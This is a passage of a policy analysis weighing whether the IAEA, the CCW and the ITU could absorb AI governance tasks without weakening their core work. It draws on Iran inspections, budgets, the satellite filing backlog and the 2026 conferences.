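The IAEA's most serious problem is Iran. Israel, joined by the United States, attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors have not had access to the key sites since. Fighting broke out again on 28 February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported the agency's finding that, as of 13 November, its inspectors had been able to visit only the Bushehr power station that autumn. Before the first attack, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. By the IAEA's standard, that is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency cannot confirm that the material is still in peaceful use.

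IAEA inspections were political long before AI could be added to them. Qazinform's *IAEA urges wider access in Iran as Tehran rejects new resolution* reports that in November 2025 the agency's 35-seat Board of Governors voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to call on Iran to grant full access. Russia and China were among those against. In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Grossi told RIA Novosti in July that the agency should formally have had access already, but that in practice access had become tied to talks between Iran and the United States.

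Governments under inspection already treat access as something to trade. If the IAEA's inspectors also visited data centres, a government angry about a ruling on AI could retaliate by delaying a nuclear visit, as Syria's treatment of chemical weapons inspectors suggests. The agency's leaders would also have to handle crises over AI with the same limited time.

This would be a poor time to retrain the IAEA's Iran inspectors to work on artificial intelligence. Some of them probably have time to spare while they cannot enter the country, but the agency needs them ready to return at short notice. Checking what became of the missing stockpile after two wars will also take more work than the inspections it replaces.

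Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, draws a different lesson from Iran. The IAEA inspects and reports but depends on the Security Council and individual governments to act on its findings, and an AI inspectorate with the same design would have the same weakness. Brundage likewise observes that almost nobody disputed the IAEA's main findings on Iran in 2025, yet the country was still bombed. Both are writing about a new body, but taking on AI would also give the IAEA itself a second field in which it could find a violation and be unable to end it.

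### Promoting nuclear power and policing it

The IAEA's statute requires it to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. These jobs can conflict, because an agency that wants more reactors has a reason to play down their dangers. In 1974, Congress split up the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had the same two jobs, because of this conflict.

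Adding AI would create a new version of the conflict, because AI companies have become important customers of the nuclear industry. In December 2025 the IAEA held its first symposium on AI and nuclear energy. One aim listed on the flyer was to support the AI industry and other new users as "active participants in the nuclear energy ecosystem". Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium* reported that participants discussed how reactors could meet the demand from data centres, which used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. If the agency also inspected AI companies, it would be policing the firms it hoped would pay for new reactors. A strict finding that closed a large data centre could leave a nuclear project without its main buyer.

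Defenders of the double task answer that it makes inspections acceptable. Governments let inspectors in and get help with nuclear technology in return, an arrangement that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes has lasted for more than five decades. Law and Ho (2023) examine whether AI governance could copy this bargain in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an agency with both tasks. A new agency could perhaps offer poorer countries computing power or access to models, but the IAEA has no AI technology to share. It could offer more nuclear help in exchange for AI inspections, but the countries that want cancer clinics and better crops from it are mostly not the ones that train the largest AI models.

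### Nuclear security after 2001

The IAEA has taken on a large new task before. Its safeguards are meant to stop governments from diverting nuclear material, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 members also worried that terrorists might steal it or attack a power station. The agency had given advice on guarding nuclear sites since the 1970s, but on a small scale. In March 2002 the Board approved a plan of action against nuclear terrorism and a Nuclear Security Fund to pay for it out of voluntary contributions. The United States was a leading donor.

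Many developing countries saw guarding nuclear sites as each government's own business and did not want advice to become obligations. They also feared that a programme Western donors cared about would take money and attention from technical cooperation, through which the IAEA helps them with medicine, farming and training. For years they resisted moving much of the programme's cost into the regular budget, which still covers only a small share.

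*AI Nuclear Security and the International Legal Framework* (2025), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, describes nuclear security as still "a solely national responsibility". The IAEA supports states with guidance, training and reviews by experts from other countries, but its inspectors cannot demand to see the guards at a reactor.

There is no good evidence that this work harmed safeguards. In 2003, a year after the fund began, members agreed to the first substantial real increase in the safeguards budget in nearly two decades and raised the target for technical cooperation in the same package. The two tasks also help each other, since a government that keeps exact records of its nuclear material is more likely to notice a theft. The developing countries' fears may even have protected the core work, because they kept the new task small and its funding separate.

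AI could follow the same route, with a voluntary fund, a separate unit and advice on request. This would probably do little harm to nuclear inspections. But supporters of an "IAEA for AI" have much more in mind than a small advisory programme, and voluntary funding would suit inspections less well than advice. The most likely donors are the rich countries that host the leading AI companies, so they would be paying for the inspection of their own firms and could stop whenever they disliked the results.

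### Which skills would carry over

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) is the most detailed comparison. Krawec looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge national nuclear programmes, and discusses three at length. The agency combines government reports, its own inspection data and other information, such as news and satellite images, and checks each against the others.

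The Open Source Information System collects news reports, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear activity. It searches twice a day, tags each item by country and facility, and uses AI to rank items by relevance. An analyst then keeps or discards each one. Krawec rates a similar system for monitoring AI as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Krawec gives a medium rating to voluntary reporting, in which governments tell the IAEA more than they must, because AI companies already publish documents about their models but decide for themselves what to include. Krawec gives the lowest rating to an AI equivalent of the itemized lists of nuclear material that facilities must submit. This would be a confidential list of every chip and server in a data centre, and no existing authority could demand one.

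These ratings give little reason to use the IAEA as a host. The tool that transfers best doesn't need the IAEA, and Krawec suggests the Global Partnership on AI, a body linked to the OECD, as a home for verification research. Only the inventory list would benefit from an official inspectorate. Its rating is low more because no such inspectorate exists than because of any technical difficulty, so it would rise if members gave the IAEA the power to act as one.

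Nuclear inspectors would bring skill in counting and sealing equipment. They compare an operator's records with the equipment on site, apply seals, install cameras and look for signs that someone has moved something. These methods would also work in a building full of chips, but judging what an AI model can do requires different skills. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that evaluating an AI system's abilities, unlike physical inspection, requires evaluators as capable as the people they inspect. Britain and the United States have institutes that test new models under voluntary agreements with the companies, and their staff have far more relevant experience than anyone at the IAEA.

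Inspectors would also have to work much faster. For material that a government could quickly turn into a bomb, the IAEA aims to detect a diversion within about a month. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours or even seconds, though he says nobody knows yet. The IAEA also has fixed measures of danger, such as 8 kg of plutonium, while AI has only rough substitutes, such as the amount of computing used in training.

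Overseeing AI would bring some benefit to the IAEA's nuclear work. IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025) records that the safeguards department invited outside experts to Vienna in January 2025 to discuss how AI could help its inspectors. IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* lists AI tools among the capabilities for which the department seeks support. A unit of AI specialists could improve the analysis of satellite images or trade records. In the earlier model of staff effort, this spillover would be positive but well below the level needed to offset the loss to the core nuclear work. The IAEA can also hire a few AI specialists for its own needs without taking on AI oversight.

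### Which governments would have to open their doors

AI inspections would have to take place mainly in the United States and China, which Klyman and Piliero say control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for advanced AI. Both are recognized nuclear powers, so each decides which of its civilian nuclear sites to offer for inspection, and the IAEA visits only a few of those. The agency gained its experience of intrusive inspection in countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons, so it would start AI work in two countries where it has little practice at insisting on access.

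The American government has shown no wish for international inspection of its AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized control of AI by international bodies. The United States also pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget.

The IAEA has already lost American cooperation once over a political dispute. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, and in September 1982 the IAEA's General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegates. The American delegation walked out, and the United States suspended its participation and payments for about five months, until the agency confirmed that Israel was still a full member. The episode fits the pattern in other organizations. The United States has strong reason not to leave for good, because nuclear inspections restrain its rivals.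 Withheld dues and blocked budgets are a more realistic danger than withdrawal, and either would reduce inspections of nuclear sites as well as data centres.

### Autonomous weapons under a 1980 treaty

Governments brought an AI question into an arms control treaty when they took up autonomous weapons in the CCW. Once a person activates such a weapon, it selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. The weapon need not use AI, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains, but AI can make its behaviour harder to predict.

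Autonomous weapons fit the CCW better than data centres would fit the IAEA. The convention restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, and its members add a separate protocol for each type, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them in battle. The treaty was designed to cover new kinds of weapons, so autonomous weapons are a new issue within its core mission, as attribution was for the chemical weapons inspectorate. However, the technical subject and the level of interest from the great military powers were new.

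Informal talks on autonomous weapons began under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2014. In 2016 the parties set up a group of governmental experts. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. By 2026 the group had agreed on the elements of a possible set of rules but not on whether the rules should be binding.

The convention has also been short of money. Its members share the cost of meetings, and by 2017 several of them, with Brazil among the largest debtors, had fallen so far behind that organizers cancelled the expert group's first session. The group finally met that November. The new work did not cause these debts, which were for the convention's ordinary meetings, but they show how little spare money the convention had when it took that work on.

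### The November 2026 review conference

Members meet about every five years to review the whole convention. The latest review conference, the seventh, ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, after negotiators had argued over a few words until past four in the morning. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had formally proposed treaty negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

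CCW members settled on two more years of work. The expert group will draw up an "instrument" and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), though Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Supporters of binding rules win easily in the Assembly because a majority is enough there, but it is not enough in the CCW.

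Nakamitsu was also disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how governments carry out the existing protocols, as wars and civilian deaths increased. The missed review is the clearest sign of harm to the host, because such reviews are its core work. Diplomats told reporters that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections to the rules of procedure.

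It is unclear whether autonomous weapons caused the review to fail, and the press reports don't connect the two. Russia had raised procedural objections before. In March 2022, weeks after it invaded Ukraine, it refused to accept the expert group's agenda, and delegates had to meet informally. Russia may be using procedure to slow the talks on autonomous weapons, in which case the new issue probably caused the convention's review to fail. Or it may be obstructing meetings of all kinds because of its isolation, in which case the review might have failed anyway. Evidence that Russian delegates had offered to drop their objections in return for weaker language on autonomous weapons would support the first explanation.

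Autonomous weapons have also taken up most of the convention's calendar. In 2024 and 2025 the expert group met for ten days a year, while the annual meeting of the parties and those on the older protocols took about five. This seems to have displaced little other work, since members last adopted a new protocol in 2003, on unexploded munitions left behind after wars. The issue has also attracted ministers, journalists and campaigners who would not have come for the older subjects, so the convention has probably gained more attention than it has lost.

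If the two years end in another deadlock, supporters of binding rules may take the subject elsewhere, as some observers and former military officers now suggest. This has happened to the CCW twice. Many governments thought its 1996 landmine rules were too weak and negotiated a complete ban outside it the next year. Another group did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Both times, the convention kept its members and existing protocols, but governments did the more ambitious work on two of the most harmful conventional weapons elsewhere.

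The IAEA's Board can decide by vote, so a dispute over AI could not stop it from acting, whereas Russia can block the CCW. But an outvoted government still controls access to its own facilities, as Iran does.

### One AI agency or many hosts

The choice between a new agency and existing bodies is part of a wider debate about whether to centralize AI governance. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) sets out the main considerations, drawing on the history of other regimes. A central body would have more political weight and would spare governments from paying for and attending many overlapping forums. It could also stop governments from choosing whichever forum suits them best. But it may be slow and brittle, and it has to choose between strict rules that few governments accept and weak rules that most do. Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that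 a well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than leaving AI to many institutions. They expected fragmentation to continue and wanted researchers to watch whether the separate bodies organized themselves.

Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi take a firmer view in *Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward* (2024). They see rivalry between states, poorly functioning international institutions and disagreement about priorities as barriers to any ambitious new agency. They would rather strengthen the loose set of institutions that already deal with AI and coordinate them better. Nabil argues similarly, adding that a body with a vague mandate over all of AI would struggle to agree on anything, and that the UN should begin with voluntary rules and less divisive subjects.

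Neither side gives much attention to how taking on AI would affect the host organizations. Spreading the work has a clear advantage for them, because each takes on only the part of AI that touches its own field. The IAEA, for example, already deals with AI in reactor control rooms and with cyberattacks on power stations, and needs no new mandate to do so. But strengthening existing institutions works only if governments fund it. If they assign new tasks and hold budgets flat, the plan would overload many organizations. Small delegations, which already miss meetings, would have to follow AI in a dozen places.

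Spreading the work also leaves a gap in inspection. Accascina argues that nearly all the UN's AI activities concern how people use the technology, and that no international body can inspect the laboratories where companies develop it. Strengthening UNESCO's ethics programme or the ITU's standards would not change this. An international body would need the right to enter the laboratories, and inspecting them is the task most likely to bring conflicts and costs like those the IAEA has faced in Iran.

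Guterres raised the question with governments again on 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados. He called on them to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). By the close of the summit, the call was for states to "begin discussions". According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, he also said that the institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, were not adequately equipped for the shift of power from states to companies. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

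His appeal left open who would do the overseeing. Governments that want inspectors but don't want to build a new agency have few options. Besides the IAEA, the only global body whose staff routinely inspect sites under an arms control treaty is the OPCW, which is already short of money. Either could perhaps take on a small, separately funded advisory role without much harm, but neither could now absorb a second inspectorate.

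## Artificial intelligence at the International Telecommunication Union

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has worked on artificial intelligence since 2017, and governments have formally asked it to since 2022. Any serious harm this has done to its original work may therefore already be visible, whereas such harm to the nuclear inspectors' work can only be predicted.

### What the ITU was set up to do

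Twenty European states founded the ITU in 1865 to connect their telegraph lines, and it now has 194 members. Its radio sector maintains the Radio Regulations, a treaty that divides the radio spectrum among uses such as broadcasting, aviation and mobile phones. The sector also records the frequencies and orbits of each country's satellites so that their signals do not interfere. The standardization sector writes technical standards that let equipment from different makers work together. The development sector helps poorer countries build networks; about 2 billion people are still offline.

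Member states meet at a plenipotentiary conference every four years to elect the ITU's leaders and adopt a strategy and a financial plan. A Council of 48 of them governs between conferences. More than 1,000 companies, universities and other groups also belong to the ITU, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026), but they have no vote at the conference.

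The ITU's mandate was growing long before AI. The Internet Society, a non-profit group that defends open internet standards, dates the growth to 1998 in its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026). Since then, the ITU has expanded from international telecommunications into information technology more widely, and members have argued about how far it should deal with the internet.

### How AI arrived

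ITU staff organized the first AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2017 to show how AI could help with problems such as disease and hunger. Members failed to agree on an AI resolution at their 2018 conference and adopted the first, Resolution 214, in Bucharest in 2022. Staff had worked on AI for about five years before the full membership gave them a formal mandate, much as officials in other agencies began working on climate change.

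The standardization sector adopted its own AI resolution in 2024, and the development sector followed in 2025. Egypt proposed the 2025 text and secured consensus after answering concerns from regional groups and individual countries, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*. None of these decisions amended the ITU's founding treaty.

Some of the ITU's work on AI came from outside the organization. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss rules for AI, and a scientific panel to advise them. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies jointly run the secretariat for both. The first dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, alongside that year's AI for Good summit. *AI beckons to everyone everywhere* (Aragba-Akpore, 2026) reports that the next will be in New York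 in May 2027. The General Assembly does not set the ITU's budget, so the governments that created this work did not have to fit it into that budget.

### From radio monitoring to school clubs

In 2025 the ITU secretariat inventoried the organization's AI work and found more than 100 activities. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) also counts more than 470 AI standards and related publications. That total includes documents still in development and does not measure how many companies use them.

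Some of the activities clearly belong to the ITU's core mission. Its engineers are writing standards for machine learning in 5G networks and for predicting the quality of phone calls. They also study how AI could help regulators monitor the radio spectrum. Other activities are much further from that mission. The ITU runs a robotics contest for young people, is setting up AI clubs for pupils aged 10 to 18 in five African countries and, with the UN's food agency, is building an AI advice service for small farmers in Lesotho.

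The best argument for the ITU's role in AI concerns telephone networks. Telephone companies already use AI to route traffic and find faults, so standards that ignored it would soon be out of date. Writing these standards is part of the ITU's core work and hardly dilutes its effort. Even the Internet Society, which usually resists a wider mandate for the ITU, supports AI studies that stay within the ITU's "technical remit" and do not duplicate work elsewhere. Many developing countries also have few engineers who can help write AI standards, and the ITU trains some of them. One project funded by Japan trained 253 people from 16 member states in 2025.

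This argument does not apply to the school clubs. They may be worth having, but they contribute little to spectrum management or network standards, so any ITU money or staff time they use is taken from the core mission. Donors reduce the amount taken by paying for part of this work. Google's charitable arm and the i.am Angel Foundation, for example, are partners in the school clubs.

### Dues that have not risen since 2006

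Each government chooses how many "contributory units" it will pay. ITU's *国际电联2026-2027年双年度预算* (2025), the Council's budget resolution, puts the total at 356 units of CHF 318,000 a year and the 2026–27 budget at CHF 327 million.

The unit has stood at CHF 318,000 since 2006, while prices in Geneva have risen by 10.5%, according to ITU's *Draft financial plan for 2028-2031* (2026), so it now buys about 9.5% less. The loss is much smaller than in the earlier flat-budget example because Geneva prices have risen by only about 0.5% a year. The secretariat calculates that a unit adjusted for inflation would be CHF 351,400 and bring in an extra CHF 54.6 million over the plan's four years.

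In January 2025 the secretariat proposed raising the contributory unit, in ITU's *Proposal for an increase in the contributory unit* (2025). The Council left the unit unchanged later that year. The Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, then said she would not propose an increase at the 2026 conference, and members will not apply any new method of setting the unit before 2032, as ITU explains in its budget information for members.

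The secretariat listed stable AI funding among the things it could not afford under the draft plan, along with the full cost of new computer systems and of keeping the ITU running while builders replace part of its headquarters. It expected to have to cut staff. In the previous four years, three world conferences had also adopted resolutions that needed more than CHF 15 million outside the budget, another case of unfunded mandates. These conferences covered radio, standards and development, so much of the unfunded work was core work, not AI.

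Some governments want the AI work but not higher dues to pay for it. The Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026) praises the AI for Good summits but also calls for zero nominal growth in the contributory unit. Without higher dues, the ITU's AI work has to rely on donors or on money left over at the end of the year. When Council members discussed the plan in spring 2026, several thought a dedicated AI fund premature and wanted AI for Good to remain voluntarily funded. Others replied that voluntary funding was a poor basis for the ITU's ambitions and might be unfair to developing countries.

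The draft gives spectrum work about CHF 100 million of the CHF 324 million planned for 2028–29. In 2030–31, funding for spectrum work rises by about 2% while the total falls slightly, so the draft does not show money moving away from that work.

### The satellite backlog

Before a country launches a satellite system, it sends the ITU a filing with the planned frequencies and orbits. The ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau checks the filing against the Radio Regulations and publishes it, so that other countries can object if the new system would interfere with theirs. The bureau should do this within four months, but by April 2026 it was taking about 14 months, according to ITU's *Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation* (2026).

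This clear decline in core work also delays income, because the ITU may count a filing fee as revenue only after it publishes the filing. At the end of 2025, it held CHF 4.2 million in fees that it could not yet count.

ITU's *Report by the Chair of the Standing Committee on Administration and Management* (2026) records that the bureau's director blamed enormous satellite constellations. Members had staffed the bureau for an era when each filing covered one satellite in a fixed position above the Earth. In December 2025 alone, the bureau received filings for about 200,000 satellites, and another operator then announced that it would file for a million. Many of these satellites may never fly, but the bureau has to process every filing. Rules that members adopted at the 2023 radio conference also require it to examine each satellite in a constellation separately.

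The bureau's own weaknesses worsened the delay. Its software is old, and the secretariat admits that some tasks depend on a single person. Council members also criticized a recruitment freeze that had applied to the whole secretariat, including offices that were short of staff. The delay affects only one type of submission, and the bureau handles the others on time.

No evidence so far shows that AI work caused the backlog, and nobody blamed AI when the Council committee debated the backlog. The satellite engineers and the people who run AI for Good belong to different sectors and have different skills. The surge in filings would have overwhelmed the bureau even if the ITU had never held an AI summit. The overload arose in the ITU's oldest field of work, and its members' own rules contributed to it.

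### Dividing the savings

AI and satellite filings competed for the same money in spring 2026. The ITU ended 2025 with a surplus of CHF 11.44 million, and the secretariat proposed to spend most of it on items the regular budget did not cover. The Council's administration committee debated the proposal, set up a smaller group to find a compromise and sent an amended resolution to the full Council on 8 May.

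| Use of the 2025 savings (CHF million) | Secretariat's proposal, April | Committee's text, May |
|---|---|---|
| Extra staff for the satellite backlog | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Software for satellite filings | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| AI | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Transfer to reserves | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The committee doubled the money for the backlog and took the extra CHF 500,000 from the planned transfer to reserves, so it did not cut AI funding. The two items for satellite filings together came to more than twice the amount for AI. The rest of the savings went to redundancy payments, office systems, the headquarters project, regional programmes and jobs for young professionals.

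The committee also tightened the terms of the AI funding. The secretariat had asked for a general sum to support "AI initiatives", but the new text limits the money to consultants and short-term staff for AI for Good in 2026–27, including 18 consultants. The secretariat had to report to the November conference on how AI for Good could sustain itself.

This arrangement is worrying for two reasons. First, the ITU had also used leftover money for AI the previous year, and a member asked whether this would become a habit. The deputy Secretary-General conceded that paying for unfunded tasks out of savings was "not sustainable". Second, part of the surplus existed only because the ITU had spent less on staff and projects. One member thought the surplus came mainly from delayed hiring and postponed work, which had held back essential activities. To that extent, the ITU paid for new AI consultants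 with money saved by leaving other posts empty.

The AI allocation was small, however, at about 9% of the savings and 0.3% of the two-year budget. The secretariat estimates that the frozen unit will cost the ITU about CHF 13.7 million a year under the new plan, which is 27 times the yearly AI allocation.

### The split in Dubai

Taking on the internet has harmed the ITU more than taking on AI. In December 2012 its members met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on how countries connect and charge for international telephone traffic. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted the treaty to cover parts of the internet. The United States and its allies wanted to leave the internet to the engineers, companies and private groups that already ran it.

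The ITU's leaders had promised to decide by consensus, but on the second-last evening Iran forced a vote on a separate clause about countries' access to telecommunications services. The clause passed by 77 votes to 33. The United States then announced that it would not sign the treaty. Eighty-nine countries signed, among them Russia, China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and many African states. Another 55 did not, including the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, India and the members of the European Union.

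CEPA, a Washington research centre, describes the changes as an attempt to assert ITU control of the internet. One of the two writers, Fiona Alexander, spent almost 20 years at the American agency that helps set US positions at the ITU. The text was milder than CEPA's description, containing vague articles on network security and bulk email and a non-binding resolution on the internet. But opponents feared that governments would later use these as a basis for censorship or tighter control.

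The split left two versions of the treaty in use, since countries that rejected the 2012 text still apply the 1988 one. It also created continuing work, as members have set up one expert group after another to discuss what to do with the treaty. When the latest group finished in January 2026, Belarus and Tajikistan were among those still proposing next steps on revising the treaty, according to *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations Concludes* (2026) by the RCC, a regional group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities. The American delegation asked the secretariat what the group had cost since 2023, according to the summary of the United States' *Final observations for the 6th meeting of the EG-ITRs* (2026).

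The damage did not extend to the ITU's most important work, managing radio spectrum, which has a separate treaty that members revised in 2015, 2019 and 2023. No country left the ITU over the Dubai conference. The 55 governments that refused to sign made a partial exit, staying out of one agreement while remaining in the others.

### What members mean by the core mission

Rival governments have been asking the ITU to concentrate on its core mission, but they disagree about what that mission includes. In January 2026 a Council working group failed to agree on a draft strategy for 2028–2031. According to RCC's *Fourth Meeting of ITU Council Working Group on Strategic and Financial Plan* (2026), members were divided over whether to limit the strategy to the ITU's technical mandate or extend it to new digital technologies in general.

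Russia wanted the ITU to be more focused. In the spring it proposed an independent review of all the organization's activities and a high-level group to decide how the ITU should allocate its money. Council members agreed about the core mandate but did not want another layer of supervision. Yet RCC (2026) reported that by July the post-Soviet group to which Russia belongs was preparing proposals on the opportunities and risks of AI for the November conference. A government can call for focus while raising new subjects if it regards those subjects as part of the core mandate.

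The United States made its demands in June 2025 in its *U.S. Comments on the 3rd Draft Report by the ITU Secretary-General* (2025), written for a policy forum. It objected to general references to climate change, to language on gender and to the UN's development goals. It also wanted the forum to leave out space debris, although it welcomed new satellite constellations. It did not complain about AI, but this is weaker evidence of American approval than it looks, because AI was not one of the forum's main themes.

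One of the American arguments undermines the charge of dilution. The delegation wrote that removing the references to the development goals would "not materially impact the ITU's work". If so, the references can hardly have taken much effort away from that work, and the dispute was more about political language than staff time.

The United States continued to support the ITU itself. In *U.S. Policy Statement* (2025), Trusty, a member of the US communications regulator, asked the ITU to deliver on its "clearly defined core mandates" and backed Bogdan-Martin, an American, for a second term. According to Convergencia Latina's *United States to fight ITU move to become internet regulator* (2026), Arielle Roth, who heads the government's telecommunications agency, said in February 2026 that she would fight any move to make the ITU an internet regulator, and she also supported the re-election.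 The United States had left dozens of international bodies the month before but stayed in the ITU. In the participation model, the US surplus is probably large, since American companies operate the biggest satellite constellation and need other countries to respect its frequencies.

A member that is unhappy with the ITU can also cut its contribution without leaving or breaking any rule. Governments choose how many units they pay, and they can choose fewer, within limits, at the next conference. The United States has long paid 30 units, or about CHF 9.5 million a year. A cut of a third would cost the ITU more than six times what it set aside for AI each year from the 2025 savings.

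Political conflict has also entered the ITU by other routes. On 1 May 2026 the Council adopted by consensus a resolution, unrelated to AI, condemning Iranian attacks on civilian telecommunications networks in the Gulf and elsewhere. WAM, the Emirati state news agency, calls this the ITU's first clear condemnation of such attacks in *ITU Council adopts historic UAE-led resolution condemning Iranian attacks* (2026). Russia had to present its spring proposals as an observer because it lost its Council seat in 2022 after invading Ukraine.

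### The conference in Doha

CEPA's writers expected a dispute over AI at the ITU's plenipotentiary conference in Doha, held from 9 to 27 November 2026. They predicted that authoritarian governments would try to extend the ITU's remit to AI and start negotiations on a treaty setting global AI rules.

The strategy was less of a problem than the January deadlock had suggested. According to ITU (2026), the Council endorsed a revised draft in the spring and sent it to Doha. InfoCom's *Η ITU θέτει προτεραιότητες για AI και ανθεκτικά δίκτυα* (2026) reports that the conference approved the strategic and financial plans for 2028–2031.

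Delegates from 179 states also agreed on a list of priorities by consensus. According to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026), the ITU is to promote "secure and interoperable" use of AI, support international AI standards and best practices for more efficient and resilient networks, and help developing countries gain the skills to benefit from AI. Other items cover submarine cables, communications on the Moon, child safety and smart cities. The list does not include an AI treaty.

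The language ties much of the AI work to networks, which probably made it easier for governments with narrow views of the mandate to accept. It is also broad enough to cover almost everything the ITU already does on AI, including the school clubs. Climate change stayed on the list, in a passage about energy efficiency in telecommunications. The United States had complained about the subject the year before but evidently did not think it was worth blocking the whole package over.

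Consensus is only limited evidence of agreement, because it means that no government objected strongly enough to stop the decision. Governments can still attach reservations when they sign a conference's final acts. The priorities also guide the ITU's staff rather than imposing AI rules on members, so governments had less to fear from them than from the 2012 treaty.

The vote for Secretary-General is also limited evidence. Bogdan-Martin won 164 of 173 votes, as Business News This Week reported, up from 139 in 2022, when her Russian rival won 25. But members usually re-elect a sitting Secretary-General by a huge margin, and her predecessor, Houlin Zhao, won 176 of 178 votes for his second term in 2018. Because the vote was not about AI, it shows only that nine years of AI work had not turned members against the ITU's leadership.

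The United States and China both won seats on the new Council, according to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026). Russia again has no seat. On this evidence, AI has not politicized the ITU in the way the internet did. The danger of politicization would return if members tried to write AI rules into the telecommunications treaty. The European Union opposed any new conference on that treaty before Doha, and the Internet Society warned that one could revive the 2012 split.

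### Looking for harm

The handling of satellite filings is the one part of the ITU's core work that has plainly got worse, but the decline cannot be attributed to its work on AI. It is hard to say whether the rest of the core work has declined at all. The ITU estimates that the number of people offline fell from 2.7 billion in 2022 to about 2 billion now, but telephone companies and cheaper phones account for most of that improvement. Its work on standards is even harder to judge, because a count of documents does not show whether engineers finished the important ones on time.

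Dilution would most likely occur in staff time. The 2025 inventory identified more than 40 staff who help to plan the AI for Good programme. The CHF 500,000 first proposed for the satellite backlog would have paid for 2.5 engineers, or CHF 200,000 each. If a post costs that much per year, 40 staff spending a fifth of their time on AI would cost CHF 1.6 million a year, about 1% of the ITU's annual budget. If they worked only on AI, they would cost CHF 8 million, or 5%. The true figure is probably nearer the lower end. This rough estimate leaves out the engineers who write AI standards, but much of their work is core work anyway.

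The cost of taking up AI depends on how the ITU would otherwise have spent the money. The bureau's new software will cost more than CHF 3 million. The savings provided CHF 1.3 million, and an earlier Council decision sets aside CHF 500,000 a year from filing fees, for a total of about CHF 2.3 million by the end of 2027. The CHF 1 million for AI would have covered the missing CHF 700,000, so members gave up something useful. But they could also have taken the money from the CHF 2.5 million for redundancy payments or the CHF 1.4 million for office systems. Extra money for engineers would have helped less quickly, because new staff may need up to a year of training before they can work at full speed.

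AI has also brought the ITU income. An official told the Council committee that about 20 new members had joined through AI for Good. If all were associates, a cheaper class of membership that costs CHF 10,600 a year, they would pay CHF 212,000 a year. Over two years, that would equal about 40% of the AI allocation. Full membership for companies costs up to six times as much per unit, and universities pay less than associates. Some of the 20 might have joined anyway. The figure also leaves out money from sponsors and donors, which mostly pays for AI projects and so does little for the ITU's other work.

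The July 2026 summit, held together with the ITU's yearly forum on the information society, also drew more than 12,000 participants from 177 countries, according to eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026). This attention may help the ITU, whose older work is easy to overlook. Other organizations write many of the most important internet and mobile standards, and AI gives companies a new reason to come to the ITU. It is less clear that these visitors stay for the core work. Members kept the unit frozen while the summits grew, so public attention has not yet persuaded governments to pay more.

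AI has probably done little harm to the ITU's core mission so far, and its benefits may make up for much of that harm. This could change in 2028, because the money for the 18 consultants is for 2026–27. The secretariat's draft for the following four years had no steady source of funds to replace it, and members are unlikely to raise the contributory unit before 2032. If donors do not fill the gap, the ITU will have to shrink AI for Good or move money and staff to it from other work.
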